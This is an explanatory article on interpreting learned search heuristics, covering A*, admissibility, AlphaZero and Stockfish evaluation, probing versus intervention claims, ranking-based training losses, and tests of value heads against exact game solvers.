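# Interpreting learned search heuristics: how to find out what a learned evaluation function has encoded

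## What a learned heuristic is and how search uses it

In artificial intelligence, a heuristic is a function that takes a state of a search problem and estimates how good it is. For a puzzle, the estimate is usually the number of moves still needed to solve it, and for a board game it is the likely result. Search programs rely on heuristics because they can almost never follow every line of moves to its end. For decades people wrote heuristics by hand. Many of the strongest programs now use a learned heuristic, which is a model fitted to data, usually a neural network. In games, a learned heuristic is also called a learned evaluation function.

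A handwritten chess heuristic might contain a line of code that penalises an exposed king. In a trained network, any such rule would have to be encoded in a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. Interpreting a learned heuristic means finding out which properties of the state those numbers encode, and whether the output depends on them. The findings are hard to judge without knowing something about the search algorithm, which determines what kinds of error matter, and the training procedure, which determines the number the network has to reproduce.

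### States, moves and the remaining cost

A search problem has states, moves and a goal. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a state is an arrangement of the tiles, a move slides one tile into the gap, and the goal is the ordered arrangement. The states are the nodes of a graph and the moves are its edges, and a move from s to s′ has a cost c(s, s′). A solution is a path from the start to a goal, and its cost is the sum of its moves' costs. Programs seldom store the whole graph, which for Rubik's Cube would have about 43 quintillion nodes. Instead, they use the rules to generate a state's successors as needed.

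A heuristic h(s) estimates h*(s), the cost of the lowest-cost path from a state s to the nearest goal. If a program knew h*, it would need little search, because it could repeatedly take the move with the smallest c(s, s′) + h*(s′). But computing h*(s) generally means solving the problem from s, so the program uses an h(s) that is faster to compute. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) gave the example of a road map, where h is the straight-line distance to the destination. This distance takes one line of arithmetic to compute, and no road can be shorter.

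### A* search

The algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proposed, A* (pronounced "A-star"), is still a standard way to use a heuristic. For each state n that it has reached, A* keeps g(n), the cost of the cheapest path to n found so far, and ranks the states by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

which estimates the cost of the best solution that passes through n. It then runs as follows.

1. Mark the start state as open and compute its f.
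2. Select the open state with the smallest f. If there is a tie, prefer a goal.
3. If the selected state is a goal, stop and return the path that led to it.
4. Otherwise close the state, generate its successors and compute f for each. Open every new successor, reopen any closed one whose f has just fallen, and go back to step 2.

A small example shows how much can depend on one value of h. Suppose two states, A and B, lie between a start S and a goal G. The path S–A–G costs 2 + 2 = 4 and the path S–B–G costs 1 + 4 = 5, so h*(A) = 2 and h*(B) = 4. Suppose also that the heuristic is exactly right for B and G, with h(B) = 4 and h(G) = 0, and that only h(A) varies.

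| State | g | f if h(A) = 4 | f if h(A) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| G, by way of B | 5 | 5 | – |
| G, by way of A | 4 | – | 4 |

With h(A) = 4, an overestimate, A* selects B and reaches the goal through it at f = 5. It selects that goal before A, which has f = 6, so it returns the path of cost 5 without expanding A. With h(A) = 2, it selects A, then the goal at f = 4, and returns the path of cost 4.

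The effect of an error depends on both its size and its location. A small overestimate at A does no harm here, because A stays ahead of B as long as h(A) is below 3. An overestimate of any size at B is also harmless, because B lies on the worse path. Two learned heuristics with the same average error can therefore behave quite differently in a search, and average error alone doesn't show this difference.

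A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates, meaning h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with such a heuristic always returns a lowest-cost path. (They used "admissible" for the algorithm; later writers applied it to the heuristic.) Their proof relies on the fact that, until A* stops, some open state n′ lies on a lowest-cost path and has g(n′) equal to the lowest cost of reaching it. If h does not overestimate at n′, then f(n′) is at most the cost of the best solution. A goal reached by a higher-cost path has an f equal to the cost of that path, so A* must select n′ first. In the example, n′ is A, and the overestimate h(A) = 4 raised f(A) above the cost of the worse solution.

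Admissibility alone is easy to achieve. The heuristic that returns 0 everywhere is admissible, but it reduces A* to Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores outward from the start without guidance. The aim is to get as close to h* as possible without exceeding it.

Consistency is a stronger condition than admissibility. A heuristic is consistent if h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + h(s′) on every step from s to s′, so the estimate never drops by more than the step's cost. If h is also 0 at the goals, adding these inequalities along a lowest-cost path gives h(s) ≤ h*(s), so a consistent heuristic is admissible. An admissible heuristic may not be consistent, however. In the example, h(S) = 4 with h(A) = 0 never overestimates, but the estimate falls by 4 on a step that costs 2. With a consistent heuristic, A* never has to reopen a closed state.

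### Training a network to estimate the remaining cost

A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic operations. Training sets its adjustable constants, called weights. The network computes in stages called layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations.

Training needs a target, the number that the loss function asks the network to reproduce for each state. If a solver for the problem already exists, its solution costs can serve. Often none exists, and DeepCubeA, a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube without human guidance, shows a way round this. As Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2026), in *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, describe it, the training target for a state s is 0 if s is a goal, and otherwise

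min over s′ of [c(s, s′) + h(s′)],

where h(s′) comes from a slightly older copy of the same network. Training then reduces the squared difference between the target and the network's current output. Knowledge of the true cost enters at the goal and spreads outward, one move at a time.

If h were a table with a separate entry for every state, this procedure would converge to h*. With a network, convergence isn't guaranteed, because adjusting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Only the cost of a single move in each target is exact, and the rest is the network's own earlier estimate. Hadar and colleagues give the example of a state three moves from the goal whose neighbours all have estimates that are too high, so the one-step target is 6. They propose running a short search from s and setting the target to the minimum, over the states at the search's edge, of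 the path cost from s plus the estimate at that state. In the example, this search reaches the goal and gives the correct target of 3.

They also point to a mismatch between the states used in training and those a search visits. DeepCubeA samples its training states at random, but a search prefers states with low estimates, so it spends much of its time where the network's values are too low. Hadar and colleagues call these areas depression regions. A network may look accurate on random states and still cause a search to explore one of these regions unproductively.

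This training does not ensure that the network is admissible or consistent, although some researchers try to build admissible networks or prove that a network is admissible. Practical solvers mostly give up the guarantee of optimal solutions. DeepCubeA uses a weighted variant of A* with f = λg + h, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and lower values trade solution quality for speed. It also expands many states at once so that a graphics processor can evaluate them together. The solutions are still often optimal or close to optimal.

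A learned heuristic can be nearly consistent and still lead A* to poor paths. In *Learning Heuristics for A\**, Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković (2022) trained a network on random graphs of 16 nodes, with a penalty for each violation of the consistency inequality, and then ran A* with it on graphs of up to 256 nodes. On the largest and most densely connected graphs, the network satisfied 99.5% of the inequalities, and A* needed about 16 iterations where Dijkstra's algorithm needed 130. But the paths it found were on average 73.5% longer than the shortest ones. A graph of that size has about 16,000 edges, so violating half a percent of the inequalities still means dozens of violations. On sparse graphs, where the learned heuristic was clearly worth using, the paths were on average less than 0.2% longer than the shortest ones.

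### Hand-written evaluation in chess

In two-player games, the heuristic estimates a position's outcome under perfect play (a win, a draw or a loss) instead of a remaining cost. A traditional chess program searches some number of moves ahead and applies its evaluation function to the positions where it stops. It then works backwards by the minimax rule, under which each side picks the move that is best for itself. Alpha-beta search is a faster form of minimax that skips branches that cannot affect the result.

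Version 8 of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, evaluates positions with a hand-written formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) summarises it as a weighted sum, v = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, in which each φ is a hand-defined feature and each w is a weight the developers tuned, partly by hand and partly automatically. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the names of the main terms that Stockfish 8 reports: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, together with the total. Mobility depends on the number of squares the pieces attack. King safety depends on, among other things, which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king and how many pawns shelter it. Most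 terms have one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blends the two according to how far the game has gone.

In an invented example, a position gets +1.0 for an extra pawn, +0.3 for mobility and −0.6 for king safety, for a total of +0.7. These terms show that the side to move is ahead and that its weakness is king safety. The formula is only accurate for quiet positions, so Stockfish 8 plays out pending captures and checks before applying it. The score it finally shows belongs to a position many moves down the tree, which makes it harder to interpret, but every contribution to it is still labelled.

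### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, has no named terms in its evaluation function. It evaluates a position s with a neural network, (p, v) = f(s). The value head outputs v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the game's outcome, and the policy head outputs p, a probability for each move. In the version that McGrath and colleagues examined, the input is an 8 × 8 × 119 block of numbers that includes the last few positions. It passes through 20 layers with 16,384 activations each before reaching the heads. The network may well represent mobility or king safety, but no part of it is labeled as either.

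The search is different too. Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree through many short simulations. Each one starts at the current position, the root, and moves down through positions that earlier simulations explored. At every step it favours moves with few visits, a high probability from the policy head, and a high average value. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once. The search adds the resulting v to the running average of every move that led there, and uses p to guide the choice among the new position's moves. After a set number of simulations (800 per move during training), the search counts how often it tried each move at the root. In match play, the engine makes the move with the most visits.

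These visit counts also provide half of the training data. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, and for each position in those games training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the final result of the game that the position came from: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The vector π holds the share of visits that the search gave to each move in that position. The first term pulls v towards the result. The second, a cross-entropy, is smallest when p equals π, so it pulls the policy head towards the moves that the search preferred after its simulations. Suppose that v = 0.4 in a game that the player went on to win, and that the policy head gave two moves 0.5 each where the search split its visits 0.75 to 0.25. The value term is then 0.36. The policy term is 0.69, and it would fall to 0.56 if p matched π.

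Better weights improve the search, which then produces better training targets. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) compares this process to a curriculum that runs from easy examples to hard ones. Both targets come from the system's own play. Squared error against z drives v towards the average result of self-play games from similar positions, which may differ from the result under perfect play. If a position is a theoretical draw but the side under pressure often makes mistakes, v should end up well away from 0. In 80% of the self-play games in McGrath and colleagues' training runs, a side resigned once the value head put its expected score at 5% or less, so the network's own evaluations helped determine some of the results it was then trained on.

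Silver and colleagues suggested why a learned evaluation might suit this kind of search. A neural network occasionally makes large errors. Minimax passes the largest of them up to the root, much as the overestimate at A spoiled the A* search above, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish 8, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The argument is a plausible explanation of that result, but it does not show that learned evaluations need averaging, because Stockfish has since adopted a neural network and kept alpha-beta search.

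### Learned heuristics in use today

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero. Its current networks are transformers that give each of the 64 squares its own set of activations and mix information between squares in every layer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version of this design added over 100 points to Leela's Elo rating (the usual scale of chess strength) and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. Leela's value head gives separate predictions for a win, a draw and a loss, from which a program can compute one expected score. A good part of Leela's skill comes from the network alone. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) let a Leela policy head play without search on the website Lichess for *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, and it reached a blitz rating of about 2,100, the level of a strong club player.

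Stockfish, which Monroe and colleagues say most people still consider the strongest engine, uses an NNUE, a type of network small enough to run inside a fast alpha-beta search. The announcement of version 19 (Stockfish, 2026) says the network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which the developers had rescored with a Leela network. Its training target is therefore now largely the output of another learned evaluation. People still help choose the input features, and the new version drops some redundant ones that describe threats and adds others that describe pairs of pawns.

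Outside games, learned heuristics guide solvers for Rubik's Cube, the 35-tile sliding puzzle and Lights Out, a puzzle of switches on a grid. Hadar and colleagues also cite uses in robotics, planning routes for chemical synthesis and compiling quantum algorithms. Most of these heuristics are neural networks, but language models have recently begun to write heuristics as ordinary formulas or programs.

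## What it means to say that a heuristic has learned something

To say that a chess network has learned mobility can mean several things. It may mean that the evaluation tends to rise when a side's pieces attack more squares, or that the number of attacked squares can be recovered from the network's activations. It may also mean that the evaluation depends on that number, or that someone can describe how the network computes the evaluation from the board. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't establish the others.

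| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output claim: the output has a certain property | h never exceeds h* | A proof that covers every state; tests can refute the claim but cannot establish it |
| Decoding claim: a reader can recover a concept from the activations | A probe, a small model that takes activations as its input, predicts mobility | The probe's accuracy on new states, compared with its accuracy from the raw input |
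| Use claim: the output depends on the network's encoding of the concept | Raising the activation that encodes mobility raises the evaluation | An intervention, a deliberate change to the activations or weights, that has the predicted effect |
| Procedure claim: the network computes its output in stated steps | The network counts attacked squares, multiplies by 0.1 and adds the material balance | An account of the steps that agrees with the weights and predicts the effect of changing any of them |

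An output claim concerns only the function from states to numbers, and it can hold for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026), the network predicts how to divide the cost of each action among several existing admissible heuristics, rather than outputting a heuristic value itself. If the shares add up to no more than the action's cost, the sum of those heuristics is also admissible. In experiments on six planning domains, the learned divisions could reduce the number of states a search expanded, compared with other non-optimal ways of dividing the costs. But admissibility does not depend on training. A network with random weights would also give an admissible heuristic if its shares obeyed the same limit, and its activations need not encode any concept that a person could name.

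### A network that carries mobility without using it

Consider a very small network with two activations in its hidden layer. For each chess position, a₁ is the material balance in pawns. The other activation, a₂, is mobility, here the number of squares that the side to move attacks minus the number that the opponent attacks. The output is

v = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂.

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the network outputs material alone. A second network is the same except that w₂ = 0.1. In one position, the side to move is a pawn up but cramped, so a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −6.

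| | Material-only network | Network that uses mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's reading of mobility | −6 | −6 |
| Output v | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Output after changing a₂ from −6 to +10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The probe reads mobility perfectly in both networks because it only has to copy a₂. No probe of this layer could tell the networks apart, because their activations there are identical in every position. The networks differ only in one later weight, so changing a₂ affects their outputs differently. Looking at outputs alone could also mislead, because the side with more pieces usually attacks more squares, and the material-only evaluation would therefore correlate with mobility over ordinary games.

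This could easily happen in a real network. AlphaZero's value head and policy head share the same layers, so the policy head might use a quantity to choose moves while the value head does not use it. Anyone who claims that a network uses a quantity therefore has to specify which output uses it. They also have to specify which activations they mean. If the material-only network had a second copy of mobility elsewhere, with a nonzero weight, changing a₂ would still have no effect, and it would be wrong to conclude that mobility was unused.

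McGrath and colleagues state that their probes of AlphaZero measure correlation and cannot establish causation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, likewise distinguish methods that observe a network from methods that alter it.

Showing that a network uses mobility does not show how the network computes it. Suppose one version of the second network counts the squares each piece really attacks. Another adds a fixed number for each piece, such as 14 for a rook (the number of squares it attacks on an empty board), and ignores any pieces in the way. Changing a₂ by one moves the output by 0.1 in both versions. To tell them apart, one has to trace how the network computes a₂, or find positions with blocked rooks, where the two versions give different counts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner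 computations into algorithms that people can understand, which means seeking procedure claims. They add that most current work covers only parts of that goal. In principle, a complete and correct description of the procedure would also settle the other three kinds of claim, because one could work out from it what the network encodes, what it uses and how its output behaves.

### Why decoding is a claim about ease of access

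It is tempting to think that when a probe finds mobility in a hidden layer, the network has added information about mobility that the board lacked. It cannot have done so. The activations are a function a(s) of the input s, and for any concept C that depends on the state,

I(C; a(s)) ≤ I(C; s).

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This result, the data-processing inequality, means that a layer can preserve or lose the input's information about C but cannot add to it. For mobility, the right-hand side is already at its maximum, because the board and the rules determine which squares the pieces attack.

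A position fully determines its mobility, so the weights add no information about it, even though they encode a great deal about chess from training on millions of games. They contribute by doing part of the calculation, so that a simple probe can finish it.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Take positions in which each side has one bishop, and let the concept be "opposite-coloured bishops", which is true when one bishop stands on a light square and the other on a dark one. The raw input has a number for each type of piece on each square. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold t. With the other pieces held still, the total is an amount for the white bishop's square plus an amount for the black bishop's square. Choose one light and one dark square for each bishop, and write the amounts as w_L and w_D for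 White and b_L and b_D for Black. The probe is right on all four combinations only if

w_L + b_D > t and w_D + b_L > t, while w_L + b_L ≤ t and w_D + b_D ≤ t.

Adding the first two inequalities gives w_L + w_D + b_L + b_D > 2t, but adding the last two shows that the same sum is at most 2t. This is a contradiction, so no linear probe can read this concept from the raw board. If a hidden activation equals 1 exactly when the colours differ, a linear probe on that layer succeeds, even though the board contained the same information.

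McGrath and colleagues could predict many chess concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's inner layers than from its input, and they took this as a sign that the network computes relevant information. This inference is reasonable because their probes were simple. A probe with unlimited computing power could work out mobility, or even the result under perfect play, from the raw board, so the comparison would show nothing about the network. A decoding claim is therefore informative only if it specifies the type of probe and how well that probe does without the network. Similarly, when a linear probe fails, the concept may still be present in a form that such a probe cannot decode.

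### Three standards for a learned heuristic

People also say that a heuristic has learned its task or matches its specification. This could mean that it agrees with the training target, that it agrees with the exact value, or that it is useful in search.

AlphaZero's value head, which learns from self-play results, shows how the first two can differ. For example, a position might be a draw under perfect play even though the side to move won 60 of 100 self-play games from it, drew 30 and lost 10. The average result is +0.5, so an output of v = 0.5 minimises the squared error, at 0.45 per game. An output of 0 would match perfect play but raise that error to 0.70. An output of 0.5 is therefore half a point away from the exact value even though training has worked as intended. It may also be the more useful estimate if the opponent makes mistakes about as often as AlphaZero did. Showing that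 training had failed would require comparing v with the self-play results, which an endgame database of perfect play does not contain.

A network can also match its target and still be of little use. Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* that training a network to imitate an admissible heuristic that a planner can already compute quickly produces, at best, a noisy copy that is no longer admissible. They recommend using the exact cost h* as the target and the admissible heuristic as a lower bound on the prediction.

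Even agreement with h* does not determine how well a search will perform. Greedy best-first search, a common method when any solution will do, always expands the open state with the lowest h and ignores the cost g of reaching it. Suppose two open states have true remaining costs of 5 and 6.

| | h for the state with h* = 5 | h for the state with h* = 6 | Mean squared error | State expanded first |
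|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 10·h* | 50 | 60 | 2,470.5 | The closer one |
| A close estimate | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.36 | The farther one |

Multiplying h* by ten makes the values poor estimates of cost but preserves the order of all states, which is all greedy search uses. The close estimate is never off by more than 0.6 but still sends the search the wrong way. In A*, by contrast, an h ten times too large outweighs g, so the search behaves much like greedy search and may miss the lowest-cost path.

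### Learning to rank states

If the order of the states is what matters, it seems natural to train a network on the order directly. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) develop this argument for both A* and greedy search in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*. They call a search strictly optimally efficient if it expands only states on the one optimal path that it returns. This happens exactly when, at every step, the open state on that path has a strictly lower rank value (g + h for A*, h for greedy search) than every other open state. The condition does not compare states on the path with each other or require any value to equal a cost.

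Exact costs do not always meet this condition. In one of their examples, a path from A to the goal E through B costs 8 + 3 = 11, and a path through C and D costs 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. The exact remaining costs are 3 at B and 8 at C, so greedy search goes to B and returns the more expensive path.

Ties cause a different problem for A*. On a 5 × 5 grid where an agent may only move left or down from one corner to the opposite one, there are 70 optimal paths, and g + h* equals 8 on every square, so A* may expand nearly the whole grid, depending on how it breaks ties. Chrestien and colleagues fitted a table of 25 heuristic values to the order implied by a single solution, and with these values A* went straight to the goal. The values ran from about −192 to +192, while the true costs run from 0 to 8. The heuristic had learned an order for expanding squares, so someone who read its values as distances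 would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing.

Their training method pairs each open state on the solution path with each open state off it. If r is the rank value of the state on the path minus that of the other, the loss for the pair is log(1 + eʳ), which is close to zero when the order is right by a wide margin. If the state with true cost 5 in the table above lies on the path and the other does not, the loss for greedy search is about 0.00005 for h = 10·h* and 0.80 for the close estimate, whereas squared error would be lower for the close estimate.

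*A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A\** (Chrestien, Komenda and colleagues, 2022) had already described another weakness of the usual squared-error training. A solved problem supplies the true cost of each state on the solution path, but not of the states beside it. A network can therefore fit the path perfectly and still give a neighbouring state a lower value, which leads the search off the path. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives an example in which two heuristics both have zero training loss, but only the one trained on rankings leads greedy search directly to a plan. Computing true costs for the neighbours is an alternative, but it requires solving a new problem from each of them.

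Chrestien and colleagues compared the losses on eight domains, keeping the type of network the same within each domain. The ranking loss designed for A* did better than squared error in A* on all of them, sometimes by a lot. In Elevators, a problem of moving passengers between floors, it solved 91% of the test problems against 36%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, networks trained on three boxes solved 76% of the six-box problems against 51%. Under greedy search the advantage was smaller. The paper describes ranking as always better, but on four of the eight domains the loss designed for greedy search only equalled squared error in the share of problems solved. (On two of those four, it did so with about half as many expansions.)

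The ranking losses in these comparisons also use states off the solution path, which squared error does not, so the comparisons change two things at once. Another loss in the same experiments helps separate the two effects because it ranks only states on the path. With this loss, A* solved 59% of the six-box Sokoban problems, which lies between the other two results. Most of the gain there therefore seems to come from using the neighbouring off-path states, and a smaller part from ranking itself, though this loss also leaves out g and so isn't an exact control. The match between the loss and the search also matters. A* solved only 37% of the largest mazes with a heuristic trained for greedy search, against 49% with the one trained for A*.

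### Later evidence on ranking and accuracy

Hao, Trevizan and colleagues simplified the training further in *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*. When every action costs the same, the ranking only has to place each state on an optimal plan ahead of its parent and siblings, because the remaining comparisons follow by transitivity. Many rankings satisfy this condition, whereas h* is unique, so there is reason to expect a ranking to be easier to learn. They trained a network to compare two states and then extracted a single score for each state from it. On the domains of the 2023 planning competition's learning track, two existing network designs solved considerably more problems when trained this way than when trained to estimate costs. The score can be negative, and it may put two states that are off the plan in the opposite order to their true costs, but neither would count as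 an error under the network's training objective.

*Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning* (Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues, 2024) weakens the requirement further by using a network to rank the actions available in a state. The network only has to get these local comparisons right and need not produce values that are consistent across the whole problem.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues report contrary results. They trained the 2023 ranking method on small problems, then compared it with similarly designed cost-estimating networks on much larger ones, using greedy search. The ranking method solved 24% of the problems in Blocksworld, where blocks must be stacked, and none in Visitall, where a robot must visit the cells of a grid. The cost estimators solved between 48% and 72% in Blocksworld and at least 97% in Visitall. In Ferry, a transport problem, the ranking method solved 61%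 and the cost estimators at most 2%.

The cost estimators in this comparison had an advantage because they learned a correction to an existing planning heuristic. But a version trained on squared error without that heuristic still solved 38% of the problems in Blocksworld and all of them in Visitall. Differences in software and tuning may explain part of the gap. Chrestien and colleagues had searched for good network settings in each planning domain, and they had tested on larger problems only in the grid puzzles. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that ranking is better in general. Search does depend on order, but a network trained on order won't necessarily get the order right on unfamiliar problems.

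In the same experiments, the more accurate network was not always more useful for search. In Visitall, a network with a mean squared error of 5.30 needed 1,683 evaluations per problem on average, while one with an error of 14.11 needed only 612. These averages varied a good deal between training runs. Large errors still tended to be harmful. In Ferry, a network with an error of about 119 solved 1% of the problems, and one with an error of 3.45 solved 98%. Chen (2025), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, found no significant correlation between training and planning measures over a million planning runs.

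Some uses also require a cost estimate rather than a ranking. Núñez-Molina and colleagues give the example of a navigation app, whose users want to know how long the journey will take as well as where to turn. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) points out that a function that only ranks states cannot be used directly in A*, where h has to be on the same scale as g. Its planner keeps one queue ordered by the learned ranking and another by a conventional heuristic, and takes states from each in turn, so that the conventional heuristic can lead the search out of regions where the learned ranking is wrong.

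## Testing a learned evaluation against known answers and against itself

The most direct way to check a claim about a heuristic's output is to run the heuristic on many states and compare its values with the right answers. Nobody knows the right answers for most positions in chess or Go, but a program can search tic-tac-toe completely, and exact solvers exist for Connect Four, Nim and chess positions with only a few pieces left. In these cases, researchers can find out where a learned evaluation is wrong and whether its errors affect play.

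### Every position of tic-tac-toe

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero agents to play tic-tac-toe, a 4 × 4 version of it, and Connect Four. The tic-tac-toe agents learned from 500,000 games of self-play, with 25 simulations per move. They soon reached a draw against a perfect opponent, which is the best possible result.

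The researchers then ran the value head on every legal position and computed its squared error against the exact value. With outcomes of +1, 0 and −1, this error can exceed 1 only if v has the wrong sign, such as −0.1 in a won position. It exceeds 3.5 only if v is close to the value of the opposite result, such as below −0.87 in a won position. Although the agents played perfectly, the errors clustered in both ranges. About 4% of all positions had an error above 3.

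The errors were worst in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training. AlphaZero trains only on its own games, and a good player avoids most positions. Grupen and colleagues trained another agent whose games began from random legal positions, so that it visited every state many times. It made almost no large errors. A network of this size can therefore represent the right values, and the ordinary agent made these errors because it had too little training data from the positions it neglected.

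In some positions the two heads contradicted each other: the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Nothing in AlphaZero's loss prevents this, because each head has its own term. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turn the value head into a second policy,

π_v(a|s) = exp(v(s_a)) / Σ_b exp(v(s_b)),

where s_a is the position after move a, valued from the point of view of the player who makes the move. They compare it with π_p, the move probabilities that AlphaZero derives from its search, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

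D_KL(π_p‖π_v) = Σ_a π_p(a|s) log[π_p(a|s) / π_v(a|s)].

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose there are two legal moves, one winning and one losing, and the agent always plays the winning one. The divergence is 0.13 if the value head is exactly right about both moves, and 2.13 if it has them the wrong way round.

The divergence can also be high when the policy and values don't contradict each other. In a drawn position with five equally good moves, exact values give each move a π_v of 0.2. An agent that always plays the same one of these moves then has a divergence of log 5, or 1.61, even though its policy and values are both perfect. This may partly explain why the agent trained from random positions had a higher divergence than ordinary AlphaZero despite its nearly perfect values. Grupen and colleagues instead take that agent's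 divergence as evidence that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy.

Agreement between the heads also does not show that either is right. On chess puzzles whose solution appears partway through Leela's network and then disappears, Sandmann and colleagues found that the value head's estimates were also low, with a mean win probability of 21.6%, against 63.0% on puzzles that the network solved.

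Grupen and colleagues propose two changes to training. With Value-Informed Selection (VIS), the agent draws some of its self-play moves from π_v instead of the visit counts. Value-Informed Symmetric Augmentation (VISA) generates the rotations, reflections and colour-swapped version of each self-play position, then adds the one whose value differs most from the original's to the training data. In tic-tac-toe, using both cut the divergence by about half and reduced the average error on poorly covered positions from 1.44 to 0.64. The share of positions with errors above 3 fell to 0.6%.

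The larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so the researchers searched for positions with large errors. They made a trained agent play its lowest-rated move at every turn for 100,000 games and collected the endgame positions where the squared error exceeded 1. This produced 10,241 positions in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four.

| | Mean squared error, AlphaZero | Mean squared error, with both changes | Divergence, AlphaZero | Divergence, with both changes |
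|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

These figures somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, because the researchers chose the positions because AlphaZero made errors on them. It is also unclear whether bringing the heads into agreement caused the improvement. Since v lies between −1 and +1, π_v never makes one move more than about seven times as likely as another. Drawing moves from it makes self-play more random, so the games visit more positions, which could also explain the improvement.

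### How search hides a wrong value

An agent can play perfectly with an evaluation that is badly wrong in places. In a hypothetical tic-tac-toe position s, X is to move and can complete a line at once. The policy head gives the winning move a probability of 0.9, but the value head outputs v(s) = −0.9, predicting a near-certain loss for X.

1. X has to choose a move in s. The search compares the moves by the average results that follow them, so v(s) itself plays no part in the choice.
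2. The first simulations follow the policy head to the winning move. The game is over there, so the search records +1 from the rules and does not consult the value head.
3. The winning move now has both the highest probability and the highest average. It collects nearly all the visits, and X plays it.
4. Now suppose that the game is one move earlier and O is considering the move that leads to s. The first simulation to reach s adds −0.9 to the average from X's side, which makes the move look excellent for O. But each later simulation goes on to the winning move and adds +1. After ten visits, the average is (−0.9 + 9)/10 = 0.81, and O plays something else.
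5. Because O avoids s, the position seldom occurs in self-play, and training seldom corrects v(s).

The search therefore both hides the error and helps preserve it. A test that only counts wins, or only reads the evaluation after a search, will miss it. Finding out what the network itself has learned also requires testing it without search.

The example depends on the search having a good policy head and being near the end of the game. If it has neither advantage, the search has to rely on the faulty values, and the errors can affect which moves are played.

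### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves with those of exact solvers in two games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, the players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

The researchers trained a second version of each agent with an extra loss term that rewarded the policy head for agreeing with the solver. They scored 60 self-play games for each version, and a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

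| Game | Training | Optimal moves in self-play games | Games without a mistake | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Ordinary | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Ordinary | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
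| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The last row resembles the tic-tac-toe result, in which an agent that never made a mistake in its own games still chose wrongly in six of 35 positions from outside them. Ordinary AlphaZero also matched the solver on every winning turn of the games that Kong and colleagues traced on square Chomp boards. But square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then copies the opponent's moves from one to the other. AlphaZero's success on square boards is therefore little evidence of how well it plays on rectangular ones.

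In Connect Four, the ordinary agent's first mistake typically came on the first or second move. The solver scores faster wins higher, so a slower winning move seems to count as a mistake, which would make this standard stricter than one based on the outcome alone. The agents may also have needed more training. Grupen and colleagues, who used 7.5 million self-play games, report that their Connect Four agents converged on an optimal strategy. These results apply to particular trained networks and don't establish a limit of the method.

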